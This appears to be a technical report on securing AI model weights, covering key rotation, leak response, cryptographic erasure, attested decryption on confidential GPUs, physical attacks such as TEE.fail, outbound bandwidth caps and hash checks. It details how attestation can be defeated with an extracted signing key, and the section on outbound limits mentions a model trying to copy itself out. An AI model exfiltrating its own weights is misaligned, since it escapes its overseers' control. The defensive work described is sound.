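| Create a new wrapping key | How the service wraps keys for future files | One request |
| Re-wrap old data keys | Which wrapping key opens the existing files | About 138 KB of data keys |
| Re-encrypt the files | The data keys and the files themselves | 24.2 PB, or 2.8 days at 100 GB/s |

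Re-encryption takes 2.8 days if the developer has deleted nothing and the storage can read and write at 100 gigabytes per second at the same time. If reads and writes have to share the 100 gigabytes per second, it takes 5.6 days. At the faster rate, the ten latest checkpoints would take just over nine minutes, and the 800 gigabytes of final weights would take eight seconds. The time needed therefore depends mainly on how many old checkpoints the developer has kept.

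Automatic rotation in a cloud service usually only creates a new key version for encrypting new data. Google Cloud warns that rotating a key neither re-encrypts existing data nor disables earlier versions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps every earlier version until the customer deletes the whole key. A developer who turns on automatic rotation may wrongly assume that the old version can no longer decrypt any data.

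To change the key on files encrypted by S3, Amazon's file store, AWS advises reading and rewriting each file. A developer that encrypts checkpoints in the training program and stores the wrapped keys itself can re-wrap those keys without touching the files. It should then confirm that every new wrapped key works, and disable the old wrapping key for a few weeks before destroying it. If a forgotten program still needs the old key, it will fail during those weeks, while the developer can still re-enable the key.

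### How long a key should last

NIST's general guidance on key management, SP 800-57 Part 1, gives the usual reasons for limiting a key's lifetime. A limit reduces the amount of encrypted data available to someone trying to break the cipher, the damage if the key leaks, and the time an attacker has to get past the safeguards around the key. With strong encryption, those safeguards usually matter more than the cipher when choosing a lifetime, because breaking into a system is easier than breaking the cipher.

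NIST considers short key lifetimes safer in general but describes cases where they increase risk. When people distribute keys by hand, each change can introduce errors, so a few careful changes may be safer than many careless ones. Keys for stored data usually last longer than keys for communications because re-encrypting all the data is burdensome.

NIST distinguishes how long a key may be used to encrypt from how long it may still be used to decrypt. For both data keys and wrapping keys, it suggests at most two years of encrypting and up to three more years of decrypting. A key that encrypts large volumes of data quickly, or wraps very large numbers of keys quickly, should be used to encrypt for only about a day or a week. NIST calls all these figures rough guidelines.

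In the example run, each data key encrypts a single checkpoint, which takes only minutes. NIST doesn't define "very large numbers", but wrapping 48 keys a day is a small load for a key service, so the two-year limit seems to apply to the wrapping key. The developer would need new keys for any checkpoint it keeps longer than five years.

These figures come from the fifth revision, published in 2020. NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* web page still listed it as current in 2026, alongside a draft of the sixth. The draft, NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), drops the time limits on keys for stored data. It would instead limit a data key to about one file or disk sector and a wrapping key to a certain number of data keys, and let both decrypt for as long as anyone needs the data. Using one key per checkpoint is already close to this. If each of a checkpoint's 1,000 shards counts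 as a file, the run would need 4.32 million data keys, which take up only 138 megabytes.

The large cloud services have different defaults:

| Service | Automatic rotation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, keys that the customer manages | Optional | 365 days unless the customer chooses between 90 and 2,560 |
| Google Cloud | On by default, according to Cloudaware | 90 days |
| Microsoft Azure Key Vault | Off by default, according to Cloudaware | Customer's choice; Microsoft advises two years at most |

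The AWS intervals come from AWS's instructions for enabling rotation, and the defaults for the other two services come from Cloudaware, a vendor of compliance software. Google Cloud itself gives 90 days as an example of a suitable interval. The two-year advice comes from Microsoft's *Configure cryptographic key auto-rotation in Azure Key Vault*. Price is hardly an obstacle, since according to AWS (2024) the first and second rotations of a key each add one dollar a month to its cost.

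### Does frequent rotation help?

Experts disagree about whether to rotate encryption keys regularly. Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v3.0.0 L2*, a security company's version of a widely used checklist, calls for yearly rotation because an exposed old key cannot open data encrypted with a new one. AWS advises against rotating keys in its service unless a rule requires it. It argues that rotation adds no security there because the service keeps old key versions and still decrypts with them.

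The two positions apply to different kinds of theft. The checklist's argument holds if someone copies the key itself, which can happen when it is stored in a file or a program's memory. If the key never leaves an HSM, an intruder is more likely to steal a login that has permission to use it. That permission normally covers both old and new versions of the key, so rotation doesn't reduce what the intruder can decrypt.

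The case for frequent rotation is even weaker for model weights. One late checkpoint contains nearly everything of value in a training run, whereas a leaked key exposes only about a tenth of a company's customer records if they are spread over ten keys. Changing the wrapping key daily would cut the number of checkpoints exposed by a leaked wrapping key from 4,320 to 48, but the last day's 48 would be worth almost as much to a thief as all 4,320. Giving each model a separate wrapping key limits the damage more than daily rotation does. Rotation also can't protect weights that someone has already copied in plaintext or along with the data key that decrypts them.

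Rotation is more useful as a rehearsal, because a team that regularly creates a new wrapping key, re-wraps the data keys and disables the old one will find out which programs break before it has to rotate keys in an emergency. For the example developer, a reasonable policy would be a new wrapping key for each training run, a yearly replacement for models in long-term use, and a full rehearsal twice a year. The developer should also replace a key immediately after a suspected leak, or when someone who could have copied it leaves.

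### Responding to a suspected leak

Thieves may test a stolen key within half an hour, as they did in the October cases that Wiz traced, so a developer needs to decide in advance what to shut off first. The choice depends on what has leaked.

If a **data key** leaks, the developer cannot revoke it, because it works on any computer that has the encrypted file. The developer should first block access to every copy of that file and check the storage logs for downloads. Re-wrapping the key does not help, because the attacker already has it unwrapped. The developer should either delete the checkpoint or re-encrypt it with a new data key, which takes about a minute, and then delete all the old copies, including backups. If someone has already downloaded the file, the developer should treat the weights as stolen. NIST also points out in its 2025 draft that an attacker with an encryption key can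 encrypt false data with it. An intruder who could write to the storage might have planted altered weights that pass the authentication check, so the developer should compare the checkpoint with a hash recorded earlier and kept elsewhere.

If a wrapping key itself leaks, every data key it ever wrapped is at risk, and those wrapped keys are stored beside the files. The developer should create a new wrapping key, use it for new saves and block outside access to the old files. It should then delete the checkpoints it doesn't need and re-encrypt the rest, starting with the released model and the latest checkpoints. Re-wrapping the data keys is not enough, because an attacker may have kept copies of the old wrapped keys.

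A leaked login does less damage if it could only use the wrapping key through the service. After cutting off the login, the developer can check the service's log to see which data keys the intruder unwrapped, and treat those as leaked. It can then re-wrap the other data keys with a new wrapping key and disable the old one, so the intruder can't unwrap any copies they took.

If an intruder takes over an administrator's account, the developer should suspend the account, end its open sessions and revoke its credentials before changing any keys, because an intruder who still controls the account could obtain the new keys too. Investigators then check whether the intruder created accounts, added permissions, exported backups or scheduled keys for deletion. Cloud services usually wait several days before deleting a key, which gives the owner time to cancel the deletion. Investigators need logs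 that the compromised account could not alter.

Disabling a wrapping key also interrupts the developer's own work. Programs that already have their data keys keep running, but a failed training run cannot restart from its encrypted checkpoints, and new inference servers cannot load the model. Preparing a replacement key and testing its permissions in advance shortens the interruption. In its 2025 draft, NIST recommends a written recovery plan that names who to notify and who will act, lists every key and its location, and explains how to obtain new keys. For model weights, the plan should also list the location of every copy of each encrypted file, since a leaked data key decrypts every copy.

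### Lost keys and recovery tests

If the only copy of the wrapping key disappears, all 4,320 checkpoints become unreadable even though the files are intact. An HSM can fail, an administrator can delete the wrong key, and a company can lose access to its cloud account. An intruder can also delete keys to demand a ransom, without touching petabytes of files.

Developers guard against this by keeping a recovery copy of the wrapping key, a practice called escrow. The copy can be in a second HSM at another site, or in an encrypted backup whose key is split among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. A developer that relies on a cloud provider's key service often cannot export the wrapping key. It can instead wrap each data key twice, once with the provider's key and once with a recovery key in its own HSM, so that either key is enough to open the checkpoint. The recovery key gives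 thieves another target, so it needs as much protection as the provider's key.

The team can confirm that the escrow works only by running a full recovery test. The team takes an encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped key from backup, asks three share holders to restore the recovery key in a spare HSM, and decrypts the checkpoint on an isolated machine that cannot reach the normal key service. It then checks every authentication tag and resumes training from the checkpoint for a few steps. Typical failures are a share holder who has left the company, a lost share, a backup that only a discontinued HSM model can read, and a missing older version of the wrapping key. The team should repeat the test whenever it replaces the recovery key or a share holder, and should test checkpoints from different months because they may depend on different keys.

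### Cryptographic erasure

Ordinary deletion only removes copies that the developer can find and control. Cryptographic erasure destroys the keys instead, so it also works on forgotten backups, tapes in a vault and files that a thief copied without the key.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, SP 800-88 Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), is the current US guidance and was completed in September 2025. According to NIST (2025), it widens the types of key that an organisation may destroy for cryptographic erasure and clarifies when the organisation may rely on externally managed keys. The July draft (NIST, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, 2025) classes cryptographic erasure as a form of "purge", meaning that even an advanced laboratory could not feasibly recover the data. It adds that this may be the only workable form of purge in cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the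 physical disks.

Erasing data by destroying its encryption keys works only if the developer encrypted all the data before storing it and can destroy every copy of the keys. In the draft, NIST rules out this method if the device held unencrypted sensitive data before encryption began and nobody had properly wiped it first, or if nobody knows whether it held such data. Destroying the keys also doesn't remove plaintext weights from crash dumps, caches and temporary files.

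Envelope encryption makes it harder to destroy all copies of a data key. Backups of a checkpoint usually include the wrapped key stored beside it. As long as the wrapping key exists, anyone allowed to use it can unwrap that copy and open the checkpoint. To erase one checkpoint, the developer must therefore find and delete every wrapped copy of its data key, or destroy the wrapping key and lose every other checkpoint that depends on it.

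A developer can plan for this by using a separate wrapping key for each group of checkpoints it will delete together. Deleting checkpoints in groups is a better reason to create new wrapping keys often than the fear of a leak. The example run could use a new key each day, making 90 keys that each protect 48 checkpoints. Before destroying a day's key, the developer would use a long-term key to re-wrap the data keys of any checkpoints it wanted to keep.

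Key escrow makes cryptographic erasure less reliable, because a recovery copy of the key can make the data readable again. In the draft, NIST advises against trusting cryptographic erasure where backup or escrow copies of the key exist, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it stored and managed those copies. Keys that software stores in ordinary files pose a similar problem, because copies may remain elsewhere on the disk. If an RSA-wrapped data key survives, a future quantum computer could unwrap it even after the developer destroys the private key.

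Backups of the key store can bring back a destroyed key. If the developer destroys a wrapping key on Monday and restores Sunday's backup on Tuesday, the erased checkpoints become readable again. If backups are kept for 30 days, the erasure is complete only when the last backup containing the key has expired. To check, engineers can keep a test file encrypted under the same wrapping key, restore the oldest remaining backup of the key store on an isolated machine, and try to open the file. If it opens, the checkpoints are still recoverable. Copies of the key may still exist elsewhere even if the file doesn't open.

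## Decrypting weights only on approved machines

A key service that checks only logins will release a data key to any program that presents a permitted login. The program then decrypts the weights into memory, where storage encryption no longer protects them from anyone with administrator rights. This risk is greatest in another company's cloud or on a customer's premises, where the administrator works for somebody else.

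Confidential computing helps restrict decryption to approved machines through two hardware features. The decrypted weights stay in a trusted execution environment, where the processor hides a running program's memory from the machine's operator. Attestation provides a signed hardware report of what a machine is and which software it runs, so the key service can withhold the data key from unapproved machines. On current AI servers, the trusted execution environment is usually a confidential virtual machine. An Intel or AMD processor isolates and encrypts the virtual machine's entire memory, and the GPUs that run the model become part of the same trusted environment.

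### Releasing a key to one machine

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes a reference architecture for running closed models on equipment that customers control. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and withholds the data key until the customer's machine has passed attestation. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard for the same purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest. Under it, the developer approves the conditions a machine must meet, and a key broker (a service that decides whether to release keys) applies them. Put together, the two designs work like this:

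1. The customer stores the encrypted weight files and starts a confidential virtual machine with the approved software.
2. The software asks the key broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
3. The software creates a temporary key pair, the transport key. The CPU signs a report that ties together the challenge, the public half of the transport key and measurements (hashes) of the running software. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
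4. A verifier follows each signature through a chain of certificates to the chip's manufacturer. It confirms that nobody has revoked those certificates and compares the measurements with approved values.
5. If every check passes, the broker fetches the data key and encrypts it with the public transport key.
6. The software opens the data key with the private half, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.

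Each check stops a different trick:

| Check | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| Fresh challenge | Replay a report from before they altered the machine |
| Certificate chain | Imitate a protected chip in software |
| Revocation | Use a chip whose key is known to have leaked |
| Measurements | Run altered software on a genuine chip |
| Transport key in the report | Forward a genuine report and collect the data key with another program |

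NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that splits the checking among several services. The broker forwards the reports to an attestation service, which gets the approved values from a third service and can send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's verifier. A machine that passes receives a token and presents it to collect the key.

The GPU's report depends on a key that NVIDIA puts into the chip at the factory. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, the company burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100 and destroys every other copy. At each full reset, the chip generates a second key to sign its reports and uses the identity key to certify it. NVIDIA's verifier looks up reference measurements for the GPU model and driver version, and stores each challenge for 24 hours to reject repeats.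 A site with no internet connection can run the verifier locally, but Nertney warns that its revocation data may be out of date, so the site may be late to learn that a chip's key has leaked.

The usual failure is that the broker refuses a legitimate machine. When a driver update changes the machine's measurements, the broker withholds the key until the developer approves the new values. Because attestation normally happens only when a workload starts, a server that has run for weeks may fail at its first restart after the update. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE lists software updates among the events that a release policy must handle. The developer should approve new values before the update goes out, and remove old values once it finds a flaw in the software they describe, because an attacker could otherwise start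 the flawed version and still pass attestation.

Withdrawing approval has a similar limit. The Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer end a customer's access, but a refusal by the broker cannot remove a key from a machine that already has it. The withdrawal takes effect at the next restart, unless the approved software must regularly renew its permission and erases the key if renewal fails.

### What the manifest's tests leave out

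OPAQUE supplies the Weight Custody Manifest as a preview, with a software kit and a public suite of 91 checks. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the checks test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. In the public demonstration, the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 checks shows that a developer's software makes the right decision when given good or bad evidence, but not that a particular server produces good evidence.

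OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence, but it comes from the company that wrote the standard. It also covers only the machines OPAQUE used, so a developer still has to test the ones it plans to use.

Such a test should focus on cases where the key must be refused. Engineers can change one file in the approved software, resend an old report, present a revoked test certificate, or start the machine with confidential mode off, and confirm each time that no key arrives. They should also try the GPU's developer mode, which keeps encryption on but unblocks performance counters. NVIDIA disables these counters in normal confidential mode because an observer might use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A policy that checks only whether confidential computing is on could approve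 a GPU in developer mode.

### What is encrypted and what is only isolated

NVIDIA's public pages describe the protection of GPU memory in conflicting ways. The zero-trust article describes workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as "memory-encrypted". *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but it also describes the GPU decrypting data as it enters protected memory and then processing it there.

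The detailed account is more convincing. In confidential mode, a Hopper GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory and blocks the CPU and other GPUs from accessing it. The weights are in plaintext there, and the GPU reads them at full speed. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so an attacker has no exposed wiring on the circuit board to tap. "Memory-encrypted" probably refers to the CPU's memory, which the Intel or AMD processor does encrypt.

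By contrast, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with separate memory chips, encrypts traffic to and from those chips, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

| Location of the weights | H100 and H200 (Hopper) | B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs in one machine | Plaintext when eight GPUs share a model | Encrypted | Not used: one GPU per virtual machine |
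| GPU memory | Isolated | Isolated | Encrypted |

Hopper and Blackwell differ mainly in the links between GPUs (NVLink). On Hopper, encrypting this traffic means sending it through the GPU's copy engines, which slows some workloads. NVIDIA therefore offers a Protected PCIe mode, which treats the links as trusted and sends plaintext over them. NVIDIA's announcement of the mode for eight-GPU H100 and H200 machines lists removing link encryption as a way to improve performance.

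A respondent in the developer-forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* agreed that a physical attack could expose this traffic, and called the design an explicit trade-off between performance and security. The attacker would need an analyser for a proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signals enough for the user to notice. These obstacles would deter a dishonest technician more than a state attacker.

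Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt the links at close to full speed, but the feature reached users some time after the hardware did. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another forum thread, a user found the links missing from a confidential machine with eight GPUs and learned that support would come in a later release. A later post confirms that the feature works on eight-GPU B200 systems with the 590 driver. A developer should therefore check the driver version as well as the chip.

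A model may also be too large for one protected machine. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 640 gigabytes, but the example model needs 800 gigabytes. The developer would have to split it between two machines, and the network between them lies outside the protected area, so the software must encrypt that traffic itself. Training is harder still, because a run on thousands of GPUs spans hundreds of virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises a much larger protected area for the next generation, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, though that is still a small part of a large training cluster.

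### The cost in speed

Encryption slows some AI work severely and other work hardly at all. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested a demanding case in which one H100 served three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters but was allowed to hold only one at a time, so it had to keep swapping them. In 20-minute runs, throughput was 45 to 70% higher with confidential mode off. The server finished 50% of requests within 40 seconds with confidential mode on, compared with 70% with it off. In both settings, it finished more than 90% within 80 seconds. The researchers mainly attribute the slowdown to the encryption and decryption involved in loading each model.

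NVIDIA's own test from 2026 kept one large model loaded. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results for Qwen3.5-397B, a model about as large as the example, on a machine with Blackwell Ultra GPUs (HGX B300). These are the vendor's figures for the loss of throughput per GPU:

| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out |
|---|---|---|
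| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance. Across the 14 combinations in its table, the average is about 96% and the worst is 92.5%. The company lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but leaves it out of the table.

The two tests measure different work, so their results are compatible. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory, so all data must pass through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. The CPU encrypts the data and puts it there, and the GPU copies it out and decrypts it. The CPU's encryption speed can limit the speed of the whole transfer. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends a newer version of the OpenSSL library because it encrypts faster, and says that designs with bounce buffers gain most from this.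 Once the weights are in GPU memory, the GPU can use them for every token without decrypting them again.

Suppose the example model runs on eight Blackwell GPUs, each of which loads 100 gigabytes of weights. At an assumed 4 gigabytes per second through the encrypted path, loading takes 25 seconds, compared with 2 seconds over an unencrypted link at 50 gigabytes per second. A server that loads the model once a day loses 0.03% of its time to the extra 23 seconds, while one that swapped models every minute would lose more than a third.

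A smaller slowdown remains during steady work. NVIDIA notes that the driver also encrypts and signs the commands the CPU sends to the GPU. The delay per command matters less when each command starts more computation, which would explain why long prompts lost less performance than short ones in most of NVIDIA's results. It does not explain why the loss for short prompts grew between 4 and 128 simultaneous requests, when each command should have been doing more work. Developers should measure their own mix of requests, including restarts, before buying hardware based on either test.

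Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer with a newer method that encrypts traffic on the link itself, if the CPU, firmware, drivers and any switch in between support it. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warns of a flaw in this method that may let an attacker with physical or low-level access to the link get the receiver to accept stale or corrupted data. A firmware update fixes the flaw, and the developer can then require the updated firmware in its list of approved measurements.

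### Trusting the software and the chip maker

Attestation identifies the software on a machine but does not show whether that software is secure. If an approved inference server has a bug that lets a user read its memory, it will still pass every check, and the weights can leak. NVIDIA lists such application flaws among the risks that its architecture does not cover. A developer can reduce the risk by approving a small program with few functions, no remote login and no way to write out the weights. Modern inference software is large and changes often, so keeping the program small takes continuing effort, and each change requires new reference measurements.

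The operator can also refuse to run the workload or switch it off. Confidential computing protects secrecy and integrity, but NVIDIA puts availability outside its scope. It also makes the key broker a point of failure, because no server can restart the model while the broker is down. The broker needs an equally well-protected backup at another site.

A deeper objection is that the developer, while no longer having to trust the machine's operator, must trust a proprietary design from one manufacturer, NVIDIA. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that detailed specifications were scarce, so the researchers had to piece the system together from fragments. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports experiments on whether data stays protected on its various routes between CPU and GPU, and its researchers disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

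For a developer that would have put its model in the cloud anyway, confidential mode reduces the number of people who can read the weights. It removes the cloud provider's administrators and adds nobody, since developers already trust NVIDIA's chips and drivers with plaintext weights. The argument is weaker for a developer that would otherwise have kept the weights in its own building, but now sends them to a customer because attestation seems to make that safe.

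### Physical attacks and stolen attestation keys

Researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments in 2025. The most serious for AI servers, TEE.fail, works against current Intel and AMD processors and, through them, against NVIDIA's confidential computing. The researchers needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They connected a probe to the wires between the processor and its memory, using equipment they priced at under $1,000.

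*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD, and Intel* traces all three attacks to the processors' use of deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Disk encryption with XTS has the same weakness. Chip designers accepted this weakness because storing a fresh nonce and tag for every small piece of memory would take up space and slow each access.

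TEE.fail exposed cryptographic keys, including in some cases the attestation key that a processor uses to sign its reports. With that key, an attacker can write a report describing an approved machine, insert their own transport key and sign it. The signature is valid, the certificates lead to the manufacturer, the challenge is fresh and the measurements match, so the broker encrypts the data key for the attacker, who can then decrypt the weight files on any computer. Help Net Security points out that a verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether the signing key was extracted.

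Checking the GPU's report as well does not solve the problem of a forged CPU report. A genuine GPU can produce a genuine report even when an unprotected virtual machine controls it, and the broker relies on the CPU's report to rule that out.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but one of their stated goals is to prevent probes on the connections to memory from leaking data. TEE.fail used such a probe. A buyer who reads only that goal would expect more protection than the hardware gives.

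How much physical attacks matter depends on who can touch the machine. In a developer's own guarded building, a remote intruder can't attach a probe, and attestation still keeps the data key from software the intruder has altered. In a public cloud, the attacker would have to recruit or place a technician. On a customer's premises, the customer has unlimited time alone with the server. OPAQUE designed its manifest for this last case, where its hardware evidence is weakest. It refers users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

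Some precautions make a stolen attestation key less useful. The broker can accept only individual chips the developer has registered, so a key from a second-hand server will not work. It can also compare key requests with the machine's known restarts, since an inference server should need the data key only when it starts. An attacker who owns a registered machine can get around both precautions by waiting for a real restart. Revocation works only after somebody has noticed the theft. A developer that sends its best model to a customer's site therefore still needs locked and monitored racks, inspections, and an enforceable contract.

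### Accelerators for the highest security level

The SL5 draft responds to these weaknesses with demands on the accelerators themselves (GPUs and similar chips). Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, the rest of the computer around it. They ask for:

- an identity key built into the hardware, and separate storage for keys that the host cannot reach;
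- memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host cannot override;
- data that stays encrypted from its origin until it is inside the accelerator, and that the accelerator encrypts again before the host can read it;
- encryption on all links between accelerators;
- a signature check on every piece of code before it runs, including the small programs that carry out single operations;
- tamper protection for the computing cores and memory, possibly with automatic erasure.

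Blackwell falls short on the second and fifth points because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment. Extracting a CPU's key would not defeat an accelerator that met the whole list, but extracting the accelerator's own key would, so the draft also calls for tamper protection.

Signature checks also don't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a hostile host could arrange approved, individually harmless operations so that together they copy the weights out. One remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also avoids having to trust the CPU. Another remedy is to merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the developer's software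 more complicated.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether accelerators that meet these demands will be available in time. Hardware features take years to develop, so an AI developer that wants them around 2028 has to influence chip designs well before then.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

All these protections can fail without anyone noticing. The SL5 draft's hardware cap on data leaving the weights' enclosed network is a useful second barrier because it doesn't depend on any of them. The cap applies equally to spies, malicious software and a model trying to copy itself out.

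| Outbound limit | 4-bit copy (200 GB) | Weights (800 GB) | Full checkpoint (5.6 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 640 seconds | 75 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 4.4 hours | 17.8 hours | 5.2 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 7.4 days | 52 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 74 days | 519 days |

These times assume the thief uses the whole connection. At 1 megabit per second, that would block the model's legitimate output for 74 days, and somebody would notice. A thief who used a tenth of the capacity would need two years to take the full weights, or about six months for the 4-bit copy. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

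The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where this is false. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so a limit of 1 megabit per second lets out some 31,000 tokens per second. That may be enough for a model that a laboratory uses for its own research. A public service that produces a million tokens per second needs about 32 megabits per second, and at that rate the example weights could leave in 2.3 days. Developers can reduce the data sent out by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by combining results inside the enclosed network and sending only a summary.

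RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building designed around such restrictions. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and connects them through data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Its designers would check the most critical components with mathematical proofs. RAND argues that developers can build these centres today with proven technology, whereas the SL5 draft depends on future, better accelerators. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects, and acknowledges that these limits make it unsuitable for general use.

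The cap restricts training across several sites the most, because the sites have to combine their updates to the weights. For the example model, one full set of updates at 2 bytes per parameter is also 800 gigabytes, so sending it once at 1 megabit per second would take 74 days of the 90-day run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative, in which couriers carry the updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives. That would allow only about 90 exchanges over the run, so a developer that adopts the cap would have to train at one site or find a method that works with that few exchanges.

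## Detecting altered or corrupted weights with hashes

Authenticated encryption detects changes made without the data key. It misses changes made before encryption, after decryption, or by someone with the key. Only key holders can check its tags, so a backup system without the key cannot use them to find a bad copy. Hashes cover these cases if the developer computes them at the right moment and either signs the reference hashes (those recorded for later comparison) or keeps them where nobody with write access to the weights can replace them.

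### Checksums and cryptographic hashes

A checksum is a short value used to detect accidental changes to data. The common CRC-32 (cyclic redundancy check) treats the data as one long binary number and keeps a 32-bit remainder from a special kind of division. It detects any one-bit error and any burst of damage up to 32 bits long, and it misses about one in 4.3 billion larger random corruptions. Disks, networks and file formats use CRCs because they are quick to compute.

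A CRC gives no protection against deliberate changes. An attacker can alter a layer of the model and then calculate which four bytes to change elsewhere to restore the file's original CRC. In the example model, those four bytes are two weights out of 400 billion. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256, and trying variants at random would take around 2^256 attempts. MD5, an older hash that some download pages still list, is not a safe substitute, because researchers have been able to make different files with the same MD5 hash since 2004.

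### Finding one changed shard with a Merkle tree

A single hash of a 5.6-terabyte checkpoint can show that something has changed, but not where. A machine that needs only part of the checkpoint would also have to read all of it to check that part. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in 1979, solves both problems. To build the tree, software hashes each piece of data separately, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

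A toy version with four shards can be worked out by hand. Suppose the shards have the hashes 12, 47, 83 and 20, and this rule replaces SHA-256 for combining a pair:

parent = 3 × left + 7 × right + 1 (mod 101)

The first pair gives 36 + 329 + 1 = 366, which leaves a remainder of 63 when divided by 101. The table shows the whole tree before and after a change to shard 3.

| Level | Original | Shard 3 changed |
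|---|---|---|
| Shard hashes | 12, 47, 83, 20 | 12, 47, 31, 20 |
| Pair hashes | 63, 87 | 63, 32 |
| Root | 92 | 10 |

Suppose two data centres each hold a copy of the checkpoint and its tree, and the roots differ. The next step is to compare the pair hashes. The first pair matches, so shards 1 and 2 are the same at both sites. The second pair differs, and comparing its two shard hashes identifies shard 3. Neither site has to reread or rehash a shard. This works only if both trees are up to date, because a tree computed last month cannot show later damage.

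A machine can also check shard 3 alone against the trusted root of 92. It hashes the shard, fetches hashes 20 and 63, and uses them to recompute the root. For the example checkpoint, with 5.34 million chunks of 1 MiB, checking one chunk takes 23 extra hashes, or 736 bytes.

For a small number of files, a manifest listing each of the model's files with its hash is simpler than a tree. If the example checkpoint has 1,000 shards, the hashes take up 32 kilobytes and identify a damaged shard just as well. A tree is more useful when there are millions of pieces, or when readers need to check small parts against one trusted value. The developer must record the piece size, because the same data cut into different pieces gives a different root. The software should also add different prefixes to data and to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that an attacker cannot pass off a pair of hashes as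 a piece of data.

### Hashing files, tensors, plaintext or ciphertext

A file's hash depends on its exact bytes, and routine work often changes the bytes without changing any weight. The example run, for instance, might save its weights as 1,000 shards and later rearrange them into eight files for an inference server. If a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is split by rows, the two files contain (1, 2) and (3, 4). If it is split by columns, they contain (1, 3) and (2, 4), so none of the file hashes match even though the weights are the same.

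Developers can avoid this problem by hashing tensors instead. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weight matrix of one layer. The software reassembles each tensor and hashes its name, number format, shape and values in a fixed order.

| Operation | Hash of encrypted file | Hash of plaintext file | Hash of each tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encrypting with a new data key | Changes | Same | Same |
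| Re-sharding | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Changing the file format | Changes | Changes | Same, if the numbers keep their format |
| Quantizing to 4 bits | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Re-encryption uses a new key and new nonces, so the ciphertext changes but the plaintext stays the same. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, which changes them, so no ordinary hash can show that a quantized model came from a particular original. The developer has to record the conversion, and can repeat it later if the conversion program gives the same output each time.

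Reassembling tensors from 1,000 machines takes network traffic. A large run could hash only the shards at each half-hourly save, and add tensor hashes for the checkpoints it decides to keep. For those checkpoints, the record should contain:

- the hash of each encrypted file, which storage and backup systems can check without a key;
- the hash of each tensor, and a root hash over all of them;
- the training step, the save's unique identifier, the hash function and the piece size;
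- for a converted copy, the root hash of its source and the version and settings of the conversion program.

Together, the two kinds of hash help engineers trace a fault:

| Encrypted file | Tensors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differs | Decryption fails | Damage or tampering in storage or transfer |
| Differs | Match | Someone re-encrypted the file without updating the record |
| Differs | Differ | Someone with the data key wrote different weights |
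| Matches | Differ | A memory or software fault during saving or loading |
| Matches | Match | No change since the save, so any error is older |

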